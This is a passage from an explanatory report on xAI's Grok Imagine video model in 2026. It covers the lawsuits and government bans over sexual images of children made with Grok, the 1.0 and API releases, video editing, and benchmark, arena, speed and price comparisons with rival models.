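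Private lawsuits followed. Plaintiffs allege that xAI left out safeguards that are standard in the industry and trained Grok on child abuse material, according to the court papers and press reports that Vergnolle cites. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over sexual images of children made with Grok while it was being sued over the same problem, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) pointed out. The suit was consistent with X's position in January that the user is to blame. Clubic reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing.

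Several governments blocked Grok without waiting for an investigation. *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (AFP, 2026) reported the bans on 22 January. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its new limits, according to The Independent. Nairametrics (2026) also lists Indonesia among the countries that acted. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok for ordinary questions, but they put pressure on X within days. Britain and the EU had not reached a decision after almost eleven months.

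## Version 1.0 and the developer release, January and February 2026

### Two releases in six days

On 28 January 2026, two days after the European Commission opened its case against X, xAI gave outside developers access to its video model. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) presents a set of functions for making clips from text, animating pictures and editing existing videos. A text prompt alone was enough, so developers did not have to choose a starting picture first, as Imagine's users had done the previous summer. (xAI has revised the page since. It still has the January date, but some of its figures are from 4 February.)

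A developer's program submits a request for a clip, receives an ID and checks back until the file is ready (TestingCatalog, 2026). Fal, ComfyUI, invideo, Flora and HeyGen, which provide tools for making AI images or video, built the model into their products.

On 2 February xAI announced Grok Imagine 1.0, "our biggest leap yet", with 10-second videos, 720p resolution and "dramatically better audio". Musk added that it was "now in wide release", according to Storyboard18 (2026). That wording is consistent with a gradual rollout, since Musk had already announced 10-second clips on 22 January and Liputan6 reported that some users had received them at random before then. For those users, the main measurable change in February was probably the higher resolution.

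Ethan He wrote on LinkedIn that the project had "almost nothing" six months earlier and that the team went from version 0.9 to 1.0 in three months, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026). The public releases were nearly four months apart, so he was either rounding or counting to an earlier internal date.

### Is the developers' model version 1.0?

xAI gave the API model no version number in January, so it is not obvious that developers and app users had the same model. They very probably did.

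The best evidence that the apps and the API ran the same model comes from xAI's launch claims. When xAI released version 1.0, it cited the API model's first place in an independent ranking, which would have been odd if the apps ran a different model. xAI's release notes list video generation as new in January and have no entry for a new video model in February. In the same notes, xAI later gives the number 1.0 to the API's basic image model, grok-imagine-image. invideo, a launch partner, calls the API's first video model "Video 1.0", and Business Today wrote that developers could use version 1.0 through the API.

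The two services had different limits on clip length, but a company can set different limits for the same model. The apps may also have run a faster version that needed fewer denoising steps. Technical details could show whether both services used the same model, but *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* points out that xAI disclosed nothing about how it had built the model.

A company can change a model without changing its name, and outsiders may notice only that the results differ. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. Summer 2026 tests of xAI's API model are good evidence about version 1.0, but they may not describe exactly what users had in February.

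### What the apps and the API offered

| | Grok apps and X | API |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | Up to 10 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds |
| Frame size | Up to 720p | 480p or 720p |
| Shape (width to height) | Several choices | 16:9, 4:3, 3:2, 1:1, 2:3, 3:4 or 9:16 |
| Sound | Made with the picture | Made with the picture |
| Frame rate | Not published | Not published |

The list of aspect ratios comes from TestingCatalog. Ethan He's post of 31 January also included 20:9, a very wide format for phone screens, but invideo lists it only for still images.

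Reports disagree about who could use version 1.0 in the apps. Dogra (2026), in *6 New Features of Grok Imagine 1.0 [MUST TRY]*, describes it as part of the paid SuperGrok plan. According to KOCPC (2026), free users could make clips of up to six seconds, and *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* also reports free access, with longer videos for paying users. Free users most likely got the new model but were still limited to six-second clips.

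xAI did not explain why developers could make 15-second clips when app users could make only 10. Developers pay for every second of video, which gives xAI less reason to limit them.

### How much larger the clips were

The earlier clips were probably 480p, though nobody has confirmed it. The API's only resolution below 720p was 480p, which adds a little support for that figure.

A 10-second clip at 720p has about 3.7 times as many pixels as a six-second clip at 480p, if the frame rate is the same. Each 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, 2.25 times the 409,920 in an 854 by 480 frame, and the longer clip has 1.67 times as many frames. At 24 frames a second, the total rises from 59 million pixels to 221 million.

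The increase in pixels per clip depended on the user's old and new clip lengths. Clips had 2.25 times as many pixels as before for users who already had 10-second clips in January and for free users still limited to six seconds. A developer who used the full 15 seconds got 5.6 times as many pixels as in the old six-second clips.

Computation grows faster than the number of pixels. With the compression used in the earlier example, a 10-second clip at 720p needs 14 times as many attention pairs as a six-second clip at 480p. xAI had to find the extra computing capacity, or save it elsewhere, for a tool that was already making tens of millions of videos a day.

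Hotshot, the start-up xAI had bought, already offered clips of this length and size in 2024. Version 1.0 brought them to a mass audience and added sound.

### Sharper detail and smoother motion

xAI promised "sharper detail and smoother motion" in a post with a short film by Dogan Ural, its creative ambassador. A larger frame has room for more detail, but nobody appears to have published the same scene made with versions 0.9 and 1.0, which would be the simplest way to check the claim.

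Oliver Campbell of the games company Capcom, an early user, gave a more mixed report. He posted a clip of a cartoon character in a fast, realistic scene, which TechSpot (2026) reproduced. He was impressed that the model could maintain the mixture of styles at speed, but he found that the picture degraded over time, was worst in the seconds that xAI had added, and got "very messy at 10 seconds".

Rädsch and colleagues ran a more careful test of motion. It uses films of 66 real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, each performed twice and shot from three angles. The model receives a single frame and a description and generates the next five seconds. A program then measures how well the generated movement overlaps with the real movement in three ways: by location, by location and timing, and by location and strength. A fourth measure, the mean squared error (MSE), compares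 the pixels directly.

Even two real takes of an experiment never match perfectly, so the agreement between them serves as the standard. For each clip, the score is

s = ¼ · [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + min(1, v₁ / r₁) + min(1, v₂ / r₂) + min(1, v₃ / r₃)],

where v compares the generated clip with the real one, r compares the two real takes, and the numbers 1 to 3 stand for the three overlap measures. The first fraction is upside down because a lower error is better. If the real takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated clip manages 0.4, for instance, that measure contributes half of its possible points.

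Grok Imagine and the open model HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked above the other four models tested: Wan 2.2, Cosmos 3, Sora 2 and P-Video. This is good evidence that xAI's model could produce plausible motion, at least in simple scenes with a fixed camera. The test does not show how much the motion had improved since version 0.9, and it left out strong competitors such as Google's Veo.

*RigidBench* (2026) covers more of those competitors, and its eight models include Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0. It tests how solid objects move and keep their shape, and no model led on all ten measures. It does not identify the version of Grok Imagine it tested, and xAI had released version 1.5 by the time the paper appeared in August.

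### Voices and music

xAI said that characters in version 1.0 could speak with expressive, emotional voices and that the music would fit the scene. KOCPC called sound the most praised part of the update. To demonstrate the voices, xAI posted two clips of talking characters, but TechSpot noticed that the lip movements still did not match the words well.

Dogra tried two prompts with dialogue. One asked for a tea seller, an office worker and a robot chatting at dawn in an Indian city of the near future, with traffic, footsteps and clinking cups in the background. The other asked for two dragons that threaten their enemies in deep voices and then roar. Dogra liked the dragons' voices very much but concluded that both videos were "far from being perfect".

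xAI's later documentation also suggests that speech remained a weakness. xAI's *Video Generation*, updated in November 2026, states that generated videos have sound by default, but promises lip-synced speech only for the 1.5 models. The expressive voices of February were therefore probably real progress in how characters sounded, with less progress in matching the sound to their faces.

There is even less evidence about music. The benchmarks described here score only the picture. In a proper test, people could watch the same clip with its own music and with music from another clip, then say which fits better. Nobody appears to have run such a test on version 1.0, so the claim rests on xAI's examples and users' impressions.

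### Prompt following and the hidden rewriter

xAI announced a "huge leap in prompt following" on 2 February and said version 1.0 understood a user's vision "even with follow up prompts". A follow-up prompt lets the user change a scene without starting again, for example by asking for rain. xAI illustrated the claim with a video, which shows that the feature could work but not how often it did.

Part of any such improvement may come from a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the video model. Ethan He told Latent Space that this is common practice and gave examples from Nvidia's Cosmos. He called video models "kinda dumb" because they follow prompts literally. He would not discuss xAI's own design.

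A rewriter might turn the prompt "a cat" into a tabby on a windowsill in the morning sun, flicking its tail as the camera moves slowly closer. xAI's sample prompts for developers already contain such details, like the light and movement in "A cat lounging in a sunbeam, tail gently swishing".

In Cosmos, the rewriter was an existing language model, which Ethan He remembered as Llama or Mixtral, and it was larger than the video model. When he once asked for a happy sheep, the result looked like computer graphics without rewriting and "so beautiful" with it, although nobody had trained the two models to work together. He argued that most recent progress in visual intelligence comes from language models, and admitted that this was "a pretty big claim".

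The experiment by Rädsch and colleagues gives his view some support. They ran each model with the benchmark's original prompts and again with improved ones, which described the action more clearly, fixed the camera, asked for a realistic scientific demonstration and limited the scene to what the prompt described. Five of the six models, including Grok Imagine, did better with the improved prompts, while Wan 2.2 did worse. In one clip made from an original prompt, a hand appeared and touched a rubber duck that was supposed to sit still. The improved prompt described a scene containing only the duck and its table.

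So a better prompt can improve the result without any change to the video model. But the researchers had seen the real videos and could correct prompts that were wrong or vague, while an automatic rewriter has to guess what the user wants. If it guesses a tabby when the user was thinking of a black cat, the clip may look better but be further from what the user wanted.

Rewriting could also explain how the apps handled follow-up prompts. If a user asks for a cat and then writes "make it night", a language model can combine the two requests into a new description, from which the video model generates a new clip. The new clip would follow the instruction, but the cat might change. Editing the first clip directly is better at keeping the same cat. xAI has not said which method the apps used.

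xAI certainly knew about rewriting, since a chat model had rewritten every prompt for its first image API in 2025. It would be surprising if Imagine did not do something similar. To find out how much of the "huge leap" came from the video model itself, someone would have to give versions 0.9 and 1.0 the same detailed prompts with rewriting turned off. No such comparison seems to exist.

### Editing an existing video

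Video editing was the most distinctive part of the January release. In the API, a developer supplies a clip and an instruction, and the model returns a changed version. Gadgetbyte Nepal (2026) reported that version 1.0 offered editing to ordinary users too. xAI advertised several kinds:

- adding, removing or swapping an object
- changing an object's colour
- changing the season, weather or time of day
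- redrawing the whole clip in another visual style
- turning a line drawing into an animation
- animating a character with a person's recorded performance

xAI's *Video Overview* gives the example instruction "Give the woman a silver necklace". This is a small change in a photograph, but an eight-second video at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. Across them, the necklace has to follow the woman's neck as she moves, disappear when her hair or hand covers it, and catch the light consistently, while everything else stays as it was.

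To remove an object, the model has to generate what was behind it. If someone removes a parked car from a street scene, the model has to fill in the kerb and shopfront that the car hid, and keep them consistent from frame to frame. Swapping combines the two tasks, since the new object may be smaller than the old one and expose some of the background.

Restyling changes nearly every pixel but should keep the scene's movement and arrangement. Performance applies a person's movement to a different character. For example, someone can record themselves waving and frowning, and the model transfers the gestures and expressions to a cartoon robot. The robot's face may have different proportions, so copying the positions of the eyes and mouth is not enough. xAI has not disclosed how its model does this.

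An edited clip keeps the original's length, aspect ratio and resolution, up to 720p. xAI's documentation from May 2026 limits the source video to 8.7 seconds, so developers have to trim a 10-second clip, the length xAI advertised for version 1.0, before editing it. They can edit a clip several times by feeding each result back in, according to xAI's *Grok Imagine API*, although small errors may build up with each round.

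Some users misunderstood the feature at first. Ethan He recalled people on X uploading a clip and writing "Edit this video to be one minute". The model could not do that because it changes a video's content but not its length. He still thought the request was reasonable, and expected that future systems would handle it by planning and combining many steps.

xAI published tests in which human raters preferred its edits to those of two competitors. There is also independent evidence, from Liu, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *V2V-Bench*, who compared Grok Imagine with Veo 3.1 and the open model Open-Sora 2 on 41 editing tasks. Their measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

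| What the score measures | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Open-Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines match the source | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Motion matches the source | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Colours match the source | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Style changes as requested | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Result matches the instruction | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Picture is free of blur and noise | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

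Grok Imagine scored better on seven of the eleven measures and Veo 3.1 on four. Grok preserved outlines and motion much better, while Veo's pictures were cleaner. The outline and motion scores call for some caution, because returning the original video unchanged would earn full marks on both. Grok's style score suggests that it did edit the videos, since that measure rewards a visible change in the requested direction.

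The test shows much less about whether the models did what the user asked. All three have almost the same score for matching the instruction. That score is another network's estimate of how well an image fits a text, and it may be too crude to distinguish a silver necklace from a gold one.

Liu and colleagues also found that Grok Imagine returned the wrong number of frames in all 41 cases. The source typically had 192 frames and the edited version had 185, a loss of about 0.3 seconds. They attribute this to difficulty with longer videos, but that seems unlikely for a model that can generate 15 seconds of video.

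The compressor is a more likely cause. Some video compressors, including the one in *Wan*, encode the first frame separately and the rest in equal groups. With groups of eight, the longest clip that fits into 192 frames is 185 frames (1 + 23 × 8), because another group would bring it to 193. The unusual limit of 8.7 seconds fits the same pattern, since at 24 frames a second it is about 209 frames, or 1 + 26 × 8. Version 1.5 also lets developers set the picture at chosen moments in steps of a third of a second, which is eight frames.

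If this inference is right, xAI's model compresses time by a factor of 8, twice as much as *Wan*, and a clip would need about half as many tokens as in the earlier example. That would help explain how xAI could generate longer clips. But xAI has not confirmed the factor, and the pattern could have another cause.

### A 50-second film from 10-second clips

Ural's 50-second film for the launch shows an android waking up, flying over a landscape and playing the cello to a large audience. In the apps, the model could make at most 10 seconds of video at a time, so the film needed at least five clips. TechSpot also described a cartoon of nearly a minute, in which a man drinks coffee at home and plays chess against himself. Its maker had combined several AI tools.

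One of two common ways to join clips is to cut between separate shots. The creator makes a still image of the android for each scene, checks that the android looks the same in all of them, animates each image and joins the clips in an ordinary video editor. Viewers accept a sudden change of place at a cut, so the clips do not have to match exactly.

The other way is to use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, which can make them look like one continuous shot. Ethan He said this sometimes works, but the quality falls when people repeat it. Each new clip starts from a generated frame and carries over its flaws. The model also receives only that frame, so it has no information about how a character sounded or what was in the room a few seconds earlier.

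Ural's method is not public, but his story has three settings, which suits the first way well. The film shows that a skilled user could keep a character consistent across several clips, but not that the model could produce a 50-second story by itself. It came from someone who represents xAI, and the number of failed attempts is unknown.

### 1.245 billion videos in 30 days

In the launch post, xAI also wrote that Imagine had generated "1.245 billion videos in the last 30 days alone", an average of 41.5 million a day.

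The figure covers the 30 days before the launch of version 1.0, because it appeared in the post that announced the launch. It is often misread. MindStudio, for example, wrote that users made these videos in the 30 days after the launch. The period began around 3 January, so most of the videos probably came from earlier versions, with some 10-second clips towards the end. The figure shows how popular Imagine already was, but it doesn't measure how people received version 1.0.

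The total is also xAI's own count, and the company did not explain what it included. Discarded attempts presumably count, so a person who made ten videos and kept one would add ten to the total. The figure does not show how many people used Imagine, or how many clips anyone shared or watched to the end.

Social Media Today (2026) asked how many of the videos were sexual and how many showed people who had not agreed to appear in them. xAI gave no breakdown. The outside estimates from January don't provide these figures either, because they covered still images that Grok had posted publicly on X.

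At 480 videos a second, a model change that added one second of processing per video would require another 480 chips running around the clock, if each chip handles one video at a time. If a clip took 10 seconds on one chip, xAI would need 4,800 chips for video alone, and more at busy times of day. With so many free users, xAI had a strong reason to keep their clips short.

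## How Grok Imagine compared on quality, speed and price in early 2026

xAI launched its API with the claim "State-of-the-art video generation across quality, cost, and latency". Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the finished clip. The evidence on quality came mostly from arenas, websites where people vote between clips from two models. For speed, xAI ran a test of its own. Its prices were public.

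### How arena rankings work

In an arena, a person watches two clips that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one, without knowing which model made which. The site then turns thousands of these votes into a rating for each model. *GenAI Arena* (2024), an academic project that ranked image and video generators this way, also tested whether AI models could replace the voters. GPT-4o did best, but its judgments of quality correlated only weakly with people's (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

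The ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two models have the ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. The zero point is arbitrary, so scores from different arenas can't be compared.

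Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates ratings from all the votes at once, according to its current *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, rather than updating them as results come in, as in chess. It uses a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. This also allows it to rate models against each other when they were rarely compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the model puts A's odds against C at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, an expected win rate of 69%.

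The calculation assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale, which is only roughly true. One model may be better at people and another at cartoons, so their ratings can depend on the mix of prompts.

### First place, but by how much?

At launch, Grok Imagine ranked first on Artificial Analysis in both text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Google's Veo 3.1, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. xAI published a table of text-to-video rankings that listed Grok Imagine first, along with Veo 3.1 Fast (4th), Veo 3 (5th), Sora 2 Pro (9th) and Sora 2 (12th). The table left out the models in second and third place.

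The second big arena was LMArena, since renamed Arena, where the public can vote. On 21 January, a week before the API's release, a Google model led LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2026) with 1,402 points. By early February, Grok Imagine was first with 1,400, and Veo 3.1 had 1,395. In text-to-video, Grok Imagine came fourth with 1,362, behind Veo 3.1 with 1,371 and Sora 2 Pro with 1,369.

Grok Imagine's five-point lead over Veo 3.1 means it should win about 50.7% of comparisons between the two. Distinguishing that from a coin toss with 95% confidence would take about 18,600 votes on that pair. In text-to-video, Grok Imagine trailed Veo 3.1 by nine points, which implies an expected win rate of 48.7%. So the two models were practically level in both rankings, though Grok Imagine placed first in one and fourth in the other.

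Later results from the same site support this reading.

| Arena ranking in 2026 | Grok Imagine's place | Score | Votes | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video, 10 February | 1st | 1,402 ± 9 | 13,668 | Google, 1,401 ± 12 |
| Image-to-video, 6 March | 1st | 1,404 ± 6 | 66,616 | Google, 1,402 ± 12 |
| Text-to-video, 27 January | 4th | 1,357 ± 12 | 7,147 | Google, 1,370 ± 14 |
| Text-to-video, 6 March | 6th | 1,358 ± 9 | 33,739 | Google, 1,381 ± 16 |
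| Text-to-video, 12 May | 8th | 1,357 ± 7 | 108,058 | ByteDance, 1,457 ± 9 |

In image-to-video, Arena gave Grok Imagine a lead of one point in February and two in March, both far inside the margins of error. AIgazine nevertheless wrote that the model had "secured" first place. The Google model that had led in January was probably Veo 3.1 itself. If so, its score fell seven points within two weeks, from 1,402 to 1,395, which is more than Grok Imagine's lead in either month.

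Arena (2026) calculated that Grok Imagine's true text-to-video rank in late January could have been anywhere from first to seventh. Its score hardly changed as many more votes came in for Arena's March and May rankings, but it fell from fourth to eighth because stronger models arrived. By May, it was expected to win only 36% of comparisons with the leading model, from ByteDance.

In February, the image-to-video ranking had two xAI entries, with 1,402 and 1,380 points. LMArena called the higher-scoring one "grok-imagine-video-720p". The other was probably the 480p version, since the API offered only those two resolutions. If so, voters preferred the higher resolution about 53% of the time. That is a small advantage for 2.25 times as many pixels, but it is several times larger than the lead over Google.

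xAI was further behind in still pictures. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces Arena's tables, lists Grok Imagine fourth in February with a preliminary 1,174 points. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led with 1,248, so Grok Imagine could expect to win about 40% of comparisons with it. FLUX.2 Max, from xAI's former supplier Black Forest Labs, had 1,169. More than a year after Aurora replaced FLUX.1 in Grok, the two companies' image models were again about equal.

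### What the votes left out

Grok Imagine's first place on Artificial Analysis was very probably for the picture alone. Artificial Analysis ranks silent clips and clips with sound separately, and Kling 2.5 Turbo, which had no sound, was near the top of the ranking that Grok Imagine led.

In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked the same xAI model eleventh and Veo 3.1 fourth. Without sound, the xAI model was fourth and Veo 3.1 was outside the top five. Early users had liked the expressive voices of version 1.0 but found that lip movements did not match the words well, which could explain the change in rankings. The gap in scores was small, however, with only 27 points between third place and thirteenth. Grok Imagine would still be expected to win 47% of comparisons with the third-placed model.

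Artificial Analysis also limits the length of the clips it compares, now to 10 seconds or a model's maximum if that is shorter. Developers could make 15-second clips with Grok Imagine, but the test would miss a face that changes in the twelfth second. It does not cover films that creators assemble from several clips either.

Rare prompts have little effect on a model's overall win rate. Suppose one prompt in a hundred shows several people in conversation, and a model that otherwise wins half its comparisons loses all of these. Its overall win rate falls by only half a percentage point, or three to four Elo points, even though someone who makes only dialogue scenes would find the model useless. Artificial Analysis has since started publishing separate rankings for categories such as physics, lettering, and dialogue with lip movements.

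Companies can also tune a model to what arena voters like. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a high ranking on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. There appears to be no proof that xAI did this with Grok Imagine. Its similar results on two arenas are mildly reassuring, but voters on both may share a taste for bright, dramatic clips.

### xAI's test of video editing

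xAI organised its own comparison for video editing, in which human raters saw edits by Grok Imagine and a competitor side by side, all at 720p. The source videos and instructions came from IVEBench, a benchmark for editing with written instructions. The table shows how often the raters preferred Grok Imagine.

| Question | Against Kling o1 | Against Runway Aleph |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 57% | 64.1% |
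| Follows the instruction better | 53.1% | 57.4% |
| More consistent | 60.6% | 63.1% |

The overall editing results correspond to Elo leads of about 49 points over Kling o1 and 101 over Runway Aleph. Both are much larger than Grok Imagine's lead over Veo 3.1 in image-to-video, so editing may have been its strongest area at launch.

xAI did not say who the raters were, how many took part, how many comparisons they made or whether they knew which model had made each edit. The 64.1% result would be distinguishable from chance after about 50 comparisons and the 57% result after about 200, but the 53.1% for following instructions would need about 1,000. Each pair of figures adds up to 100%, so xAI either did not allow ties or removed them.

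Independent evidence supports the general pattern in xAI's test, where Grok Imagine led both competitors by more on consistency than on following instructions. Liu and colleagues compared it with different rivals and found it well ahead at preserving the source video's outlines and motion, but only barely ahead at matching the instruction (0.619, against 0.616 for Veo 3.1). Their automatic scores for the six measures specific to editing correlated closely with three people's ratings (0.905), although those people judged edits of only four videos.

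### Physics and prompt following

Arena votes show which clip people prefer, but people may like a clip that ignores half the prompt. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models follow prompts, using 319 pairs of them. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real image, either from a car's camera or of a robot arm, and differ in one physical detail. In one pair, a grey van drives level with the camera car, which then either accelerates or brakes hard. The prompts do not specify which vehicle ends up in front, so the model has to get that right without being told.

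Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair of clips with four yes-or-no checks. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed, for the four best of the nine models.

| Model | Actions differ as asked | Physics is right | Scene stays the same | Outcome is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 49.2 | 42.6 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 70.5 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
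| Seedance 2.0 | 41.7 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 34.8 | 23.8 | 74.9 | 21.0 | 38.6 |

The paper came out in May 2026, so it very likely tested version 1.0. Grok Imagine leads Veo 3.1 by about 10 of 1,276 checks, which is another tie. Its lead over ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 is larger. But Seedance shared the top score in Artificial Analysis' June ranking for video with sound, 133 points ahead of Grok Imagine. Voters evidently liked its clips for reasons other than an accurate response to physical details.

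The test's use of an AI judge, Gemini, is a modest weakness. Cai and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with human ones on 421 samples and found 82% agreement, close to the 84% agreement between people. Any bias towards Google's own video model would have helped Veo 3.1, not Grok Imagine.

Even the best model failed almost half the checks. Across all nine models, the outcome was right in 40% of pairs when the prompts changed how hard something moved or pushed, 14% when they changed how slippery a surface was, and 7% when they changed an object's weight. A light cup and a heavy one can look identical in the starting picture, and the models seem to respond mostly to visible differences. No model got the outcome right in more than 26% of pairs when the prompts changed the order of events.

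In Rädsch and colleagues' comparison with real filmed experiments, Grok Imagine shared the top two places with the open model HunyuanVideo 1.5. In *What-If World*, HunyuanVideo 1.5 came eighth of nine. It passed 64% of the physics checks on single clips but only 12% of those on pairs. It can apparently continue a scene plausibly without responding much to the detail that changed in the prompt. Grok Imagine did well in both tests, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

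Small changes in a test can still change how the models rank. Rädsch and colleagues corrected an older benchmark, in which they found unclear prompts for 69 of 198 videos and stray movements in 59, such as motion unrelated to the experiment. Wan 2.2 came first under the old prompts and scoring, but Grok Imagine and HunyuanVideo 1.5 moved ahead of it after the corrections.

### Fewer denoising steps

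A video model that needs 100 denoising steps must run its main network at least 100 times for every clip. Ethan He told Latent Space that the biggest speedup comes from step distillation, which trains a model to generate a clip in far fewer steps.

The full model, called the teacher, generates videos in, say, 100 steps, and a second model, the student, learns to reach similar results in 10 or fewer. An ordinary model cannot take such large steps because its first prediction is a blurred average of many videos. But the teacher can follow a fixed path from each sample of noise to one particular video. In this form of distillation, the student has one target for each sample and does not need to average.

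Ethan He offered another explanation. The teacher has to learn from all the extremely varied video on the internet, while the student only has to learn the teacher's output, which is simpler because the teacher is a model of limited size.

Some methods also train the student against a network that spots fakes, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). The student then only has to make a video that looks real, rather than reproduce a specific one. This is easier, but the student can succeed with a narrow range of safe results, so the clips may become less varied. Developers often combine several methods to limit such problems.

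Ethan He recalled that Nvidia's Cosmos had versions with four and eight denoising steps, and that a related model that converted one image into another could work in a single step. If each step takes two seconds, going from 100 steps to eight cuts denoising time from 200 seconds to 16. The time needed to decode the video and send it to the user stays the same.

Step distillation does not have to make video look worse. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking from late 2026, gives a four-step version of the newer Cosmos 3 model 1,275 points without sound and the full version 1,253. xAI has not confirmed that Grok Imagine uses step distillation, but it very likely does, since Ethan He said that models in commercial use usually run in only a few steps, and xAI has a strong reason to save computation on a free service that makes tens of millions of videos a day.

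### How long a clip took

For its speed test, xAI ran 10 prompts 10 times each on every model, generating eight-second clips at 720p. It measured the total wait for each clip, checking once a second whether the video was ready, and reported the median.

Repeating each prompt was sensible, because waiting times vary with the load on a service. The main weakness is that xAI reached the models through different services. It used its own API for Grok Imagine, Google's Vertex for Veo, OpenAI's API for Sora and the reseller Fal for the rest. The results therefore reflect differences in queues and hardware as well as in the models. xAI's API was also new, and if the company ran the test before the launch, few other customers were competing for its chips.

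*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports less favorable figures from Artificial Analysis for the launch period, along with the prices developers paid.

| Model | Average time per video | Price per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Vidu Q2 | 39 seconds | Not given |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89 seconds | $4.20, without sound |
| Grok Imagine | 110 seconds | $4.20 |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | 167 seconds | Not given |
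| Sora 2 Pro | 448 seconds | $30 |
| Veo 3.1 | Not given | $12 |

By this measure Grok Imagine was in the middle. It took about a quarter as long as Sora 2 Pro but almost three times as long as Vidu Q2. The article does not give the clip lengths, and the models differ in resolution and sound, so these times measure how long a customer waited rather than how efficient each model was.

The many reports that Grok Imagine was fast came from people using the apps, often for short clips at low resolution, so they don't necessarily conflict with a wait of 110 seconds. If that wait was for a 10-second clip at 720p, a six-second clip at 480p might take 8 to 30 seconds. The lower figure assumes that time is proportional to the number of attention pairs, and the higher one that it is proportional to the number of tokens. The apps may also have used fewer denoising steps.

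### Prices

xAI charged developers $4.20 per minute of video with sound, or 7 cents a second. A second of video thus cost as much as a single still image had cost on xAI's API in March 2025. A 10-second clip came to 70 cents, compared with $2 for Veo 3.1 and $5 for Sora 2 Pro at the launch prices in the table.

The price of Veo 3.1 is uncertain. Artificial Analysis listed it at $24 a minute in June, twice the earlier figure of $12. The lower price may have been for video without sound, or the two sources may have used different settings. Artificial Analysis also quotes prices for 1080p where a model offers it, while Grok Imagine stopped at 720p, so part of the price gap reflects the difference in resolution.

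Grok Imagine cost about one-seventh as much as Sora 2 Pro, but OpenAI's ordinary Sora 2 is a more informative comparison because its rating was almost the same. In June, Sora 2 cost $6 a minute and scored 1,080 points with sound, while Grok Imagine cost 30% less and scored 1,078. Every cheaper model in that ranking scored at least 102 points lower, a clear drop in quality.

Customers also pay for failed attempts. If a clip costs c and a fraction q of clips are usable, each usable clip costs c/q on average. At the launch prices, Veo 3.1 would have had to produce usable clips almost three times as often as Grok Imagine to match its cost per usable clip, and Sora 2 Pro about seven times as often. Arena scores don't measure those fractions, since a voter can prefer one of two unusable clips. But with ratings this close, differences that large are unlikely for ordinary prompts. They are more plausible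 for difficult scenes, such as a conversation between three people, where a cheap model may need many attempts.

xAI has not published what a clip cost it to make, so the low price may not mean that the model was cheap to run. The company was new to this market and may have accepted a loss to attract developers.

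## Longer videos, version 1.5 and Image 2.0, March to December 2026

### Why chained clips get worse

Version 1.0 made clips of up to 10 seconds in the apps and 15 through the API, so anyone who wanted a longer video had to join several. For a continuous shot, some creators used the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. Ethan He told Latent Space that the picture gets worse after a few rounds of this.

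Each new clip carries over the flaws in its starting frame, and a still frame doesn't show how objects were moving. A ball in mid-air could be rising or falling, so the next clip may send it the wrong way.

A frame has no sound either, so a man who was speaking may finish his sentence in a different voice. If the camera has turned away from a red lamp, the last frame doesn't show it, and when the camera turns back, the model may put a green lamp or a window there.

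Ethan He recalled that Google's Veo 3 extended a video using about the last second of the previous clip instead of a single frame. A second of video shows which way things are moving and may include a little speech. He thought this worked slightly better, but said that a video extended to a minute this way still looked much worse than the first clip. The red lamp would also be lost if it had been out of view for more than a second.

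### Keeping earlier footage in context

By June 2026 Imagine had a video extension feature, built by a small team under Ethan He, that continues an existing clip. By his account, the model can draw on all the footage it generated before, including who was speaking and which objects had appeared.

The obvious way to do this is to give the model every token of the earlier footage along with the new footage. Ethan He said Nvidia's Cosmos used 50,000 to 60,000 tokens for five seconds of video. At that rate, a 50-second video would take about 500,000 tokens, and videos of several minutes would take millions.

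Attention makes the problem worse. Suppose a model adds 10 seconds to a 50-second video, at 10,000 tokens a second. A separate 10-second clip would have 100,000 tokens. Including the earlier footage raises the total to 600,000 and multiplies the number of attention pairs by 36. The model can avoid much of this increase by processing the old footage once and storing the results, since that footage no longer changes. Then only the new tokens have to attend to the whole video, which takes six times as many pairs as the separate clip. But the stored results need a lot of memory, and each extension requires more computation than the last.

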